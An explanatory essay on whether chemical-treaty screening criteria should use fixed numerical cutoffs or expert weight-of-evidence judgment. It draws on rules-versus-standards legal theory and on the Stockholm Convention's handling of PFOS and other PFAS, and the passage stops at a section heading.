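# Numerical cutoffs versus weight-of-evidence judgment in treaty hazard screening criteria

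## How a treaty decides what to put on its list

Screening criteria are tests that experts apply to a candidate for international control, such as a pesticide that one government wants every government to ban, before they decide whether to study it in full. A criterion can be a numerical cutoff, which is a fixed value of a measured quantity. For example, a chemical might meet the criterion if half of it remains in soil after six months. A criterion can also call for a weight-of-evidence determination, in which experts consider all the relevant evidence together and weigh each item by its quality and relevance. Most procedures mix the two. Governments and companies have argued for decades over the right mixture in chemical law, and the same argument has arisen over missile exports and, more recently, advanced AI models.

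Some treaties need such tests because the list of things they control is expected to change. Negotiators can name those things in the body of a treaty, but then each addition means reopening the treaty itself. Where they expect the dangers to change, they usually put the names in an annex and agree on a simpler way to amend it. CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, and the United Nations drug conventions have lists of this kind.

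One example is the Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001 and which now has 186 parties. It covers persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which are carbon-based chemicals that last a long time in the environment, build up in living things, travel far from where people release them, and cause harm. The first list had 12 entries, including the insecticide DDT, and negotiators already thought more were likely, according to the campaign network IPEN (2009). By January 2026 the list had 37 entries (Ohno Woodall, 2026, *Ongoing GMP efforts of the Stockholm Convention Secretariat*). Annex A holds the chemicals that parties must eliminate, Annex B those they must restrict, and Annex C the unwanted by-products whose release they must reduce. An addition binds most parties automatically after a year, though some can opt out and others have chosen to opt in case by case.

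### From proposal to listing

The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* divides the procedure into five stages. A party proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC), made up of 31 experts nominated by governments, then screens the proposal against criteria for persistence, build-up in living things, long-range transport and adverse effects. If the committee is satisfied, it gathers more information and writes a risk profile, which it uses to decide whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough harm to warrant global action. If so, it writes a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls and their social and economic consequences, and makes a recommendation. The Conference of the Parties, where the member governments meet, then decides whether to list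 the chemical and on what terms.

Screening only determines whether the committee examines a chemical further. Norway and the European Union nominated two flame retardants used in plastics, known as DBDPE and TBPH, for the committee's September 2026 meeting. The committee's job at that stage was to look for initial evidence of POP characteristics and decide whether to draft a fuller profile, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* explained beforehand. Later stages take much longer. The pesticide methoxychlor passed screening in 2019, but the committee did not recommend a ban until January 2022. If screening rejected nothing, the committee's 31 part-time experts would have to spend years on every nomination.

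The parties have listed every chemical that the committee has recommended, so its decisions matter more than its advisory status suggests. Article 3 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) also requires parties that already assess new pesticides or industrial chemicals to consider the committee's screening criteria and aim to keep new POPs off the market.

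### Numbers, open clauses and judgment

A chemical can meet the Stockholm Convention's screening criteria even if it misses a numerical cutoff. For example, Annex D of the convention, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, sets half-life cutoffs for persistence but also allows for a chemical that is "otherwise sufficiently persistent". This is an open clause, meaning treaty wording that lets a candidate meet a criterion through other evidence when the cutoff is not met or cannot be applied.

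Suppose a laboratory finds that half of a chemical breaks down in soil in 150 days, short of the six-month cutoff, but geologists find the same chemical in lake mud that settled forty years ago. With only the cutoff, the committee would have to reject the laboratory result as too low and ignore the mud. The open clause lets it ask whether the test soil was unusually warm or rich in microbes, how well the geologists dated the mud, and which finding better reflects conditions where the chemical ends up.

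The treaty has no formal weight-of-evidence provision. The closest is an instruction in Article 8 that the committee apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way" and take all the information into account "in an integrative and balanced manner". Lawyers would call the six-month figure a rule, because the negotiators decided in advance what it covers, and the Article 8 instruction a standard, because they left others to decide later how it applies.

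### Hazard and risk

Chemical regulators distinguish between hazard and risk. Hazard is a substance's inherent potential to cause harm, while risk is the probability and severity of harm after exposure under defined conditions. Both definitions follow the glossary in the European Commission's *The Second Report on Harmonisation of Risk Assessment Procedures*. Two grams of a toxic, long-lived compound in a chemist's sealed flask are a serious hazard but pose very little risk. If a company sprays a thousand tonnes of the compound on cotton fields, the hazard is the same but the risk is far larger. The Stockholm bans reflect this difference by generally exempting the small quantities used in laboratory research.

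Screening is mostly about hazard, but it also involves exposure, because finding a chemical far from its source is already evidence of exposure and the proposing government should, where possible, compare harmful doses with detected or predicted levels. The committee weighs risk fully later, in the risk profile. Hazard comes first because exposure data are scarce when a chemical is new, and because nobody can remove a POP from the Arctic once monitoring stations find it there. The drawback is that the committee sometimes starts work on a chemical whose real-world risk turns out to be hard to establish.

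The committee agreed in 2024 that the brominated dioxins and furans, a family of by-products from processes such as uncontrolled waste burning, met the screening criteria. A year later it considered a draft risk profile, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) describes the debate. Andreas Buser, the Swiss expert who drafted the profile, said that up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, far more than anyone has data for. For many of them the drafters had relied on read-across, inferring a chemical's properties from those of a close relative, in this case the chlorinated dioxins already on the list. The Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, called the information fragmented, pointed to the lack of studies on cancer in humans and wanted to rule out local sources of the pollution. Members from India and the Maldives also found the evidence unconvincing. Fifteen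 members supported adopting the profile while gathering more information, but the committee did not reach consensus and postponed the decision for a year.

The Secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions (2025) announced agreement that the group met all the criteria for POPs, but no full consensus on whether global controls were warranted. This account separates hazard from risk, perhaps more clearly than the meeting did. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a smaller working group had failed to agree on long-range transport and harm to human health, which are both screening criteria.

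### The measures behind the cutoffs

Five measures are common in chemical screening. One describes how long a chemical lasts, and the other four describe how it builds up.

**Half-life** is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down in water, soil, sediment or air. If 100 kg of a pesticide with a half-life of six months enters a field, 50 kg remains after six months, 25 kg after a year and about 0.1 kg after five years. With a half-life of two years, nearly 18 kg would remain after five years.

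Laboratories usually estimate the half-life of a long-lived chemical by measuring its loss over a shorter period and extrapolating, usually on the assumption that a constant fraction breaks down each day. A difference of ten percentage points in a 60-day test can move a chemical across the six-month cutoff, since a 15% loss gives a calculated half-life of about 256 days and a 25% loss gives about 145 days. The result also depends on temperature, because most breakdown slows in the cold.

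The **bioconcentration factor (BCF)** is the concentration of a substance in an aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. If fish contain 5 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight and the water contains 0.001 mg per litre, the BCF is 5 ÷ 0.001 = 5,000 litres per kilogram. The Stockholm cutoff is a value greater than 5,000, so this chemical would just miss it, but would meet it if the fish contained 5.1 mg per kilogram. Researchers normally measure the BCF in laboratory tanks, where fish take up the chemical only from the water. The Stockholm criteria also accept the bioaccumulation factor, which includes the chemical that wild fish take up from contaminated food.

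The **biomagnification factor (BMF)** is the concentration of a chemical in an animal divided by its concentration in the animal's food. If seals have 12 mg of a chemical per kilogram of fat and the fish they eat have 3 mg per kilogram of fat, the BMF is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. A BMF above 1 means the chemical becomes more concentrated from prey to predator. Researchers usually compare concentrations in fat because differences in body fat between predator and prey would otherwise affect the ratio.

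The **trophic magnification factor (TMF)** extends the comparison to a whole food web. Researchers give each species a trophic level, roughly its number of steps up the food chain, with plants at level 1. They then plot the base-10 logarithm of the concentration against the level and fit a straight line. If the concentrations are 1, 3 and 9 micrograms per kilogram of fat at levels 2, 3 and 4, the concentration triples at each step. The line then has a slope of log 3, or about 0.48, and the TMF is 10 to the power of that slope, which is 3. As with the BMF, a value above 1 indicates magnification. Because the TMF averages over many species, one unusual predator-prey pair affects it less, but measuring it takes considerable fieldwork.

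Measuring **log Kow** requires no animals. A chemist shakes the substance in a flask with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves somewhat like fat, and measures its concentration in each. If the octanol contains 200 mg per litre and the water 0.002 mg per litre, the ratio is 100,000, or 10 to the power of 5, so log Kow is 5. The test is cheap, and software can often estimate the value from the chemical's structure alone. Under the Stockholm criteria, a log Kow above 5 can replace the BCF only when there are no data on uptake in aquatic species.

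### Proxies and the two ways to be wrong

Each of these numbers is a proxy for harm, something people can measure and expect to go along with it. Often one proxy stands in for another. Log Kow stands in for the BCF, the BCF for build-up through the food web, and that build-up for the dose that a polar bear or a nursing infant eventually receives. The reasoning can fail at any step. Octanol is a fair model of fat, for example, but PFOS, once common in carpets and fire-fighting foam, builds up in animals by binding to protein and doesn't dissolve readily in fat. Many long-lived substances do no damage, so persistence alone doesn't establish harm. The Stockholm negotiators set figures for half-lives, build-up and log Kow but none for adverse effects, where the committee has to judge whether the evidence justifies considering the chemical.

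Because a proxy is imperfect, any cutoff will sort some candidates wrongly. A false positive passes the test but does not pose the danger the treaty is meant to prevent, while a false negative poses that danger but fails the test. In an invented example, 10 of 100 chemicals build up dangerously in wildlife. A BCF cutoff of 5,000 might identify 6 of the 10 but also pass 4 harmless chemicals. Lowering the cutoff to 2,000 might identify 9 but pass 20 harmless ones. In general, moving a cutoff reduces one kind of error by adding to the other, and only a better measure or more evidence can reduce both.

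A false negative at the screening stage is harder to correct than a false positive. A false positive takes up the committee's time, but Article 8 allows the committee to set the proposal aside once the risk profile is done. A false negative ends the review unless a government acts. Any party may resubmit a rejected proposal, and if the committee rejects it again, the party may take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, which can order the review to go ahead. This remedy works only if a government cares enough to use it, and it doesn't help a chemical that no government ever nominates. Lenient screening followed by a strict review therefore makes sense, and lenient screening is easier to defend here than it would be if passing led straight to a ban.

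Leniency does not settle who bears the burden of proof. In the 2025 dispute over brominated dioxins, the Zambian member, Nosiku Munyinda, asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met, and added that a lack of scientific certainty should not hold the proposal back. Xiao replied that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to move the chemicals forward. In effect, they disagreed about which error was worse, and no numerical cutoff in an annex could have resolved that.

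A cutoff at least lets both sides know in advance what they would have to show. Suppose a chemical has a measured bioconcentration factor (BCF) of 4,900 and keeps turning up in Arctic seals. If 5,000 is a strict cutoff, the committee must screen the chemical out, however much of it the seals contain. If the experts may weigh all the evidence, they can let the chemical through, but its manufacturer could not have predicted that from the cutoff and may suspect that the experts had made up their minds beforehand. A treaty therefore has to settle how far experts may depart from the cutoff.

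## What legal theory predicts about fixed rules and open standards

Legal scholars have studied that choice for about fifty years, mostly in domestic law, under the heading of rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to "ensure safe driving" is a standard. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this pair to show how the choice affects who decides what. A police officer enforcing the speed limit only has to establish how fast the car was going, while an officer told to ensure safe driving also has to decide what counts as safe.

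### Why rules get some cases wrong

Every rule rests on a generalisation. Lawmakers who set the minimum driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers on the road and know that age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it does not keep out reckless adults. In a screening criterion, over-inclusion produces false positives and under-inclusion produces false negatives.

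In Schauer's account, a minimum licensing age of sixteen is a rule because officials follow it even in cases where it gives the wrong result. He calls such a generalisation entrenched. If the licensing office gave a licence to every fifteen-year-old who seemed careful enough, sixteen would be only a rule of thumb, whatever the wording of the statute.

The distinction is therefore a matter of degree. A committee treats 5,000 as a rule if it rejects the chemical found in Arctic seals simply because its BCF is 4,900, and as a rule of thumb if it gives the figure no special importance. Schauer also describes a position in between, "rule-sensitive particularism", in which the committee decides the case on its merits but gives some weight to the value of keeping to a settled figure. It might then admit the chemical only if the seal data were strong enough to justify the disruption to companies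 that had relied on 5,000.

The direction in which officials depart from a rule also matters. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and one who turns away a bear widens it. Widening usually looks like the larger assertion of power, though Schauer adds that this depends on which mistake one thinks is worse. The Stockholm Convention's open clause on persistence allows the committee to widen the criterion, but contains no matching permission to exclude a chemical that exceeds the half-life figures.

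### What a drafter gives up

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) distinguishes three qualities that a drafter might want in a rule. A rule is transparent if its readers agree on what the words mean, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker intended. A precisely worded rule can still lack some of these qualities.

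Diver's main example is the 1959 American rule that nobody may fly a commercial airliner after turning sixty. He compares it with a ban on any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, and with a set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. The ban on unreasonable risk is close to the policymaker's aim, but people will disagree about whom it covers. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

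Adding exceptions to a rule or factors to a standard doesn't remove its weaknesses. If a rule that bars pilots from flying at sixty exempts those who are robust, someone has to define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while the ability to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. If a standard instead bars pilots who pose an unreasonable risk, listing considerations such as age, alertness and skill clarifies little unless the drafter also fixes how much each one counts. Weight-of-evidence provisions often have this weakness, since they may list the kinds of evidence to consider but leave the weighting to experts.

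Diver expects the best mixture to vary with the job. Clear, simple wording suits small cases that officials handle in large numbers, such as driving licences, and offences that are easy to conceal. Looser or more intricate wording suits decisions where a mistake would be very serious, or where officials have to predict the effects of something complicated.

Large rule-making bodies have a further reason to prefer open wording, because each extra member with different values makes a precise text harder to agree on. Open wording is especially attractive when a smaller group will fill in the meaning later. By this reasoning, treaty negotiators should lean towards open criteria, since scores of governments have to agree on the text and a small committee can then decide how it applies.

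*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that precise, binding commitments make a government's promises more credible because they make it harder for the government to interpret a treaty in its own favour. But such commitments take more effort to negotiate, and governments are wary of them when they can't foresee the consequences. Abbott and Snidal treat precision and delegation as separate choices, so governments can agree on vague wording and still let a body they trust interpret it.

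### Paying before or after

Economists of law combine these trade-offs into a single sum. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) was the starting point, and Diver loosely based his own list of costs on it. His list covers how well people comply, how many cases are decided wrongly, the cost of writing the rule and the cost of applying it.

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either way, somebody has to find out whether, for example, dumping a certain solvent is dangerous. Under a rule, lawmakers do that work once and everyone uses the result. Under a standard, officials repeat it for each case, and so does any company that wants to know whether its conduct is legal.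 A rule therefore takes more work to create and less to use, which makes it worthwhile when the same question recurs often but mostly wasted effort when the question hardly ever comes up.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how simple the law is. Diver's pilot tables are a complicated rule, while an official can apply a vague standard by considering only one fact. A cutoff misclassifies chemicals because it is simple, not because it is set in advance. In principle, lawmakers could write everything an expert would consider into a rule, if they could identify it all and were willing to do the work.

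An invented example compares the costs of using a cutoff and using expert judgment. A regulator has 1,000 candidate chemicals, of which 50 are hazardous. With a cutoff, it misses 10 of the 50 and lists 30 harmless chemicals. With experts judging all the evidence, it misses 3 and lists 15 harmless ones. Each miss costs 100 units and each wrong listing costs 10. Assessing each chemical costs 0.2 with the cutoff and 2 with expert judgment, and drafting the cutoff costs 300. The table gives the total costs for 1,000 candidates and for 100 candidates at the same error rates.

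| Cost | Cutoff, 1,000 candidates | Judgment, 1,000 candidates | Cutoff, 100 candidates | Judgment, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong listings | 300 | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| Deciding cases | 200 | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Drafting | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,800** | **2,450** | **450** | **245** |

Excluding drafting, each candidate costs 1.5 on average with the cutoff and 2.45 with judgment. The cutoff therefore saves 0.95 per candidate and recovers its drafting cost after about 316 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the cutoff is cheaper even though it causes more than twice as many errors, because the experts' time is so expensive. With 100 candidates, judgment is cheaper because the regulator would spread the drafting cost over too few cases.

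The result depends on how harmful a miss is. If a missed hazard counted as a loss of 200 instead of 100, judgment would do slightly better even with 1,000 candidates, with a total loss of 2,750 against 2,800. This is the reasoning behind Diver's advice to use flexible wording where mistakes are very harmful.

The Stockholm list is still short, so on volume alone Kaplow's argument favours judgment by the treaty's committee. A national agency that checks hundreds of new industrial chemicals a year against the same criteria has a much better case for a cutoff.

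### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the regulator drafts the cutoff once. If each revision also costs 300, the cutoff is still slightly cheaper after two revisions, at 2,400 against 2,450, but a third takes it to 2,700. Each version has to last for about 316 candidates for the cutoff to stay cheaper. Revision can also be slow, and an outdated cutoff keeps producing errors until it is changed. American pilots had to retire at 60 until 2007, when Congress raised the age to 65. The Stockholm parties can change the figures in Annex D only by consensus.

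The example also assumes that nobody designs a chemical around the cutoff. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) noted that people find ways around simple legal commands. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted such evasion among the faults of rules, along with their tendency to go out of date. Suppose the makers of 7 of the 40 hazardous chemicals that the cutoff catches alter them just enough to pass. The regulator then misses 17 hazardous chemicals, its costs rise to 2,500, and judgment becomes cheaper than the cutoff.

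That calculation favors the experts because it assumes that they detect every alteration. It also assumes that the altered chemicals are as dangerous as before. If a manufacturer shortens a chemical's half-life from eight months to five and the chemical does less damage as a result, the cutoff has done some good. The problem arises when a company improves the measured value without reducing the danger. A low BCF may be a poor sign of safety for chemicals designed with the test in mind, even if it is a fair one for other chemicals.

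Pressure on the decision-maker weakens the case for judgment. With 100 candidates, of which 5 are hazardous, judgment had a total cost of 245, compared with 450 for the cutoff. If lobbyists persuade the experts to let 2 of the 5 through, the cost of judgment rises to 415, which is still lower than the cutoff's. If the experts let 3 through, it rises to 515, and the cutoff becomes the better choice.

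Diver argues that how hard a group lobbies depends on how cheaply it can organise as well as on how much it has at stake, so a few companies can have more influence than a large public whose members each stand to lose a little. He thought it plausible that this explained why the American criteria for renewing television licences stayed vague for thirty years. The vagueness benefited existing broadcasters, because challengers could not tell what would win and had to spend heavily to find out. A 1969 estimate put the cost of preparing an application in a major market at $250,000, and only 17 contested hearings took place from 1961 through 1978.

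### The case for numbers and the case for judgment

Supporters of numerical cutoffs usually argue first that they are predictable. A manufacturer can measure a chemical's half-life, compare it with the cutoff and decide whether to keep developing the chemical. Schauer, who defends rules in some settings, thinks people often overstate this advantage. A cutoff is only as predictable as the measurement behind it, and laboratory half-lives are uncertain near the cutoff. Vague words can also become predictable. Diver points out that if everyone in aviation had come to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the two versions of the pilot rule would be equally clear. A committee that decides consistently and publishes its reasons can achieve similar clarity, though it needs many cases.

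Numerical cutoffs should also lead to equal treatment, since the same figure applies whichever country makes the chemical. But equal treatment does little good if the measure is irrelevant. Diver gives the example of a rule barring anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from being a pilot, which officials could apply with perfect consistency. The usefulness of a cutoff therefore depends on how closely the measured quantity tracks the harm, which differs from one chemical to another.

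The argument about lobbying seems stronger. Schauer treats rules largely as ways of allocating power. On this view, a strict treaty cutoff keeps the decision with the negotiators, while an open criterion gives much of it to the committee. Companies can lobby over the cutoff, and later over exceptions. Diver expects defenders of the age limit to constantly resist requests for waivers and perhaps to grant some eventually. Still, negotiators choose a figure before they know most of the chemicals it will cover, whereas a committee decides when a particular manufacturer already knows how much it stands to lose.

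The main argument for judgment is that experts can fit the decision to the case. They can allow for a warm test soil, or for a chemical like PFOS, for which log Kow is a poor measure. But experts also make mistakes. Diver writes that a drafter who chooses a clearer rule may be exchanging errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. He gives the example of American immigration officials, who had discretion over permanent residence for foreigners already in the country on temporary visas. A study found that the immigration service eventually reversed more than ninety percent of the initial denials that applicants appealed. Applicants with good cases were presumably the most likely to appeal, so the figure overstates how often officials were wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that discretion reliably fits the decision to the person.

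Judgment also lets experts use a new kind of test as soon as they trust it, while a cutoff stays the same until someone amends it. But it lets a member who dislikes the likely outcome delay the decision by asking for another study, and it can be hard to tell whether such a request is scientific caution or obstruction. With a cutoff, it is clear when there is enough evidence to decide.

### How rules and standards converge

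In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*, Schauer (2005) argued that officials given an open standard tend to build rules inside it, because making a fresh choice in every case is a burden. He had also argued that officials soften strict rules by adding exceptions, so that rules and standards become more alike in practice. Much of this debate assumes that officials keep the two distinct.

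Fixed rules loosen when the people applying them make exceptions. Police officers ignore drivers who are two miles per hour over the limit, and courts read an exception into a statute when its plain meaning gives an absurd result. Open standards can also become more like rules as decisions accumulate. A committee that has accepted dated lake sediment as evidence of persistence in three cases will find it awkward to refuse it in the fourth, and chemical companies will soon start collecting sediment cores to support their own cases.

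There are reasons to doubt that rules and standards converge completely, so the negotiators' choice of wording may still matter. A committee that departs from a published cutoff has to explain why, whereas members who follow a private rule of thumb may never have to mention it. Convergence also doesn't refute Kaplow, because a standard that has become fixed through precedent is in effect a rule that officials wrote late, doing the work one case at a time. Since precedent depends on cases, a committee with only a few nominations a year will develop its own rules slowly, and an open criterion may stay open for a long time.

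Regulators can also combine the two methods from the start. In the worked example, the regulator could apply the cutoff to all 1,000 candidates for 200, then pay experts another 200 to examine the 100 closest to it. If all the cutoff's errors lie among those 100, and the experts reduce them to the 3 misses and 15 wrong listings they would have made anyway, the errors cost 450. With drafting at 300, the total is 1,150, well below the cost of either method alone. The saving depends on the errors clustering near the cutoff. If a chemical builds up in animals by a route that the test doesn't measure, its score may be far from the cutoff, and the experts won't examine it.

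## PFOS: listed although it fell below the cutoff

The Stockholm committee faced this question at its first meeting, in Geneva in November 2005. Sweden had proposed a worldwide ban on perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), a chemical used in carpets and fire-fighting that builds up in protein instead of fat. Its bioconcentration factor in laboratory tests was well below the cutoff of 5,000. The committee still decided that PFOS met the screening criteria, without stretching the treaty's wording very far.

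### What Annex D requires

Under Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, the proposing government has to identify the chemical and then show that it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | Numerical cutoff | Other ways to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over two months in water, or over six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to justify consideration |
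| Bioaccumulation | BCF or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow over 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high build-up in other species or high toxicity; or monitoring data from living things |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over two days, for chemicals that travel significantly through air | Levels of potential concern far from the source; or monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
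| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data pointing to possible harm |

The alternatives to the numerical cutoffs for persistence and bioaccumulation are open-ended, so a chemical could satisfy all four criteria without meeting any numerical cutoff. The two-day half-life in air applies only when a government uses a chemical's properties or computer models to show long-range transport. A government with measurements from the Arctic doesn't need it.

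The alternatives to the numerical cutoff for bioaccumulation are surprisingly broad. High toxicity is one of the "other reasons for concern", even though a chemical can be very toxic without bioaccumulating, and toxicity already has its own criterion.

Article 8(3) gives the committee a different kind of latitude by telling it to be flexible and transparent. The experts who drafted the criteria in the 1990s had discussed the word "flexible" at length. According to the POPs Review Committee's *Report of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2005), members understood it to mean that a chemical that did not fully meet one criterion but met all the others would qualify on the weight of evidence. The chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, added that chemicals meeting every criterion might get priority if the committee was short of time.

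The committee therefore had two ways to pass a chemical with a low BCF. It could find other evidence of bioaccumulation, as it did for PFOS, or it could accept that the evidence was weak and let the other three criteria make up for it.

### The 2005 screening

*Decision POPRC-1/7 on perfluorooctane sulfonate* sets out the POPs Review Committee's reasoning in barely two pages, following the order of Annex D. The committee had little difficulty establishing the chemical identity of PFOS itself. Sweden had also proposed 96 substances that might break down into PFOS, and the committee left those for the risk profile.

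Persistence was the easiest criterion. PFOS did not break down in any of the tests with water, light or microbes, so the experts had no measured half-life to compare with the cutoff, only a minimum. One test, run at 50°C to speed up any reaction with water, gave a minimum of 41 years.

For bioaccumulation, the experts recorded BCF values in fish of 240 to 1,300 at steady state, when fish absorb a chemical as fast as they lose it. A kinetic estimate, which divides the rate of uptake by the rate of loss, went up to 2,796, or about 56% of the 5,000 cutoff. The kinetic estimate is probably more reliable. It came from a test on bluegill sunfish, which needed about 152 days to lose half of their PFOS. At that rate, if uptake and loss followed the usual simple model, the fish would have reached only a fifth of their final level after 49 days, when the testers considered the level steady. Some of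 the lower values may therefore come from tests that ended too soon.

Log Kow could not be used either, because PFOS is surface-active. It gathers at the boundary between water and another liquid, so shaking it with octanol and water does not give a meaningful ratio of its concentrations in the two.

The experts then considered the alternatives to the cutoff. Under "other reasons for concern", they noted that aquatic and land vertebrates eliminate PFOS very slowly. They also cited a two-generation rat study in which PFOS affected development at low doses and the highest dose without an observed effect was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. Under monitoring data, they found that field measurements confirmed that PFOS builds up in land and marine mammals. They concluded that the evidence for the criterion was sufficient.

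Measurements far from any known source showed that PFOS travels long distances. The experts also recorded an estimated half-life in air of 114 days, which is 57 times the cutoff but a poor guide to how PFOS travels, since it hardly evaporates. It probably moves on airborne particles, in water, and as more volatile chemicals that later turn into PFOS. The air cutoff suited PFOS about as badly as the BCF did, although here the mismatch favoured listing.

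For adverse effects, the experts wrote "No evidence provided" beside the direct evidence option and relied on toxicity data, including the developmental effects in mammals. They had also used this kind of finding to support bioaccumulation. A manufacturer could fairly object that harm to rat pups does not show that a chemical builds up, although the slow elimination and the monitoring data would probably have been enough without the toxicity findings.

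The committee concluded that PFOS "fully meets" the criteria. It did not need to argue that three strong criteria outweighed a weak one.

### Why the BCF missed it

The fish test suits chemicals like DDT, which pass from the water through the gills, dissolve in body fat and stay there. The same affinity for fat makes them build up in the seals that eat the fish. Most of the pollutants that worried scientists in the 1990s behaved this way.

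PFOS fell below the cutoff for reasons that the committee set out in its November 2006 risk profile. The text appears in a summary of PFOS hazards from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *ペルフルオロオクタンスルホン酸の危険性の概要*. PFOS repels fat as well as water, and in animals it binds to proteins in the liver and blood, such as albumin. Animals also take it up from food, which a test with contaminated water leaves out. Fish can release PFOS through their gills because it is fairly water-soluble, but bears cannot breathe it out because it barely evaporates.

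Field data showed that PFOS builds up in mammals far more than the fish test had indicated. Polar bears in the Canadian Arctic had between 1,700 and more than 4,000 nanograms of PFOS per gram of liver, more than any other individual organohalogen, a class that includes DDT and PCBs. The bears had a BMF above 160 relative to the seals they eat. Mink in the United States had a BMF of 22 relative to local fish, and seals in the Bothnian Sea had one above 60 relative to salmon.

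Those ratios are rough. PFOS collects in the liver, so comparing a predator's liver with the whole body or muscle of its prey exaggerates the increase. In a second mink study, the BMF ranged from about 145 to 4,000, depending on the prey. The committee described such values as hypothetical. But even if the polar bear figure were ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be 16. A study of a food web ending in lake trout also found a TMF of 5.9.

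The committee also considered whether PFOS might stop building up once it had filled all the binding sites on the proteins. In fish, the concentration in blood plasma rose almost in proportion to the concentration in the water up to 0.3 mg per litre, far above what researchers find in nature. In monkeys, it rose steadily at the two lower doses and levelled off only at the highest. The committee concluded that saturation was unlikely to protect wild animals.

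### The same route for other PFAS

PFOS is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of synthetic chemicals with fluorine attached to chains of carbon atoms. The parties listed it in 2009. Governments then proposed several other PFAS for listing, and the committee again relied on evidence from air-breathing animals.

The first was perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which manufacturers used in making non-stick plastics. The European Union proposed it in 2015, and the POPs Review Committee found that October that it met the screening criteria. In its *Risk profile on pentadecafluorooctanoic acid* (2016), the committee accepted that PFOA has only a low to moderate tendency to build up in species that breathe water. It relied instead on evidence that PFOA becomes more concentrated up the food chain in mammals, and noted that people take two to four years to eliminate half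 of it.

Norway proposed listing perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS) in 2017. Companies had often used it to replace PFOS, and the campaign network IPEN calls it a "regrettable" substitute. Its BCF is also below 5,000, because fish excrete it fairly quickly through their gills. But people take 8.5 years on average to eliminate half of it, with estimates from 2.2 to 27 years, according to the POPs Review Committee's *Risk profile on perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS), its salts and PFHxS-related compounds* (2018). The parties agreed in 2022 to ban it without exemptions, according to the Australian *Chemical Profile PFHxS*.

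By 2018 the committee was describing the standard BCF as a less meaningful measure for PFAS in general, not only for the chemical under review. Schauer predicted that open standards would harden in this way. A better numerical cutoff might not have removed the need for judgment. If the negotiators had added a TMF cutoff of 1, someone would still have had to decide which studies to trust, because the values for PFHxS ranged from 0.1 to 4.3.

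Canada's 2021 proposal went further, covering long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (PFCAs) with 9 to 21 carbon atoms. Some fish studies had found BCF or bioaccumulation factors above 5,000 for those with 9 to 14 carbons, so part of the group could meet the numerical cutoff. There was evidence that others build up in predators, but no field data existed for the longest, those with 19 to 21 carbons.

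At the screening meeting in January 2022, Jianxin Hu, the Chinese member, warned of a "dangerous precedent" if the committee advanced substances with no data and no sign of commercial production (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022*, 2022). Supporters replied that read-across from the shorter acids was good enough for screening, and that the committee could narrow the group later. Hu accepted the full range as a compromise, on condition that the longest acids be dropped if the next stage produced no data on them.

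The next stage of review produced no data on whether some of the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids build up in organisms, but they stayed in the group proposed for listing. The POPs Review Committee's *Risk profile for long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, their salts and related compounds* (2023) bases its conclusion for these acids on read-across from similar ones. Each acid differs from its neighbour by one carbon atom and two fluorine atoms. Laboratory methods are poor at detecting the longest ones, so a failure to find them proves little. The parties listed the group in 2025, according to *Proposal to nominal D4, D5 & D6 as persistent organic pollutants*, a notice from BASA, a trade association for adhesives makers.

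The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker than the one for PFOS, where the committee had measurements from polar bears and mink. For the longest acids, the committee inferred build-up from chemical resemblance, but build-up does not always increase with molecular size, because very large molecules often cross cell membranes less easily. The strongest reason for including these acids may be practical, since they tend to occur in mixtures with the shorter ones and a ban that stopped at 18 carbons would leave part of the mixture uncovered.

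### McLachlan's two errors

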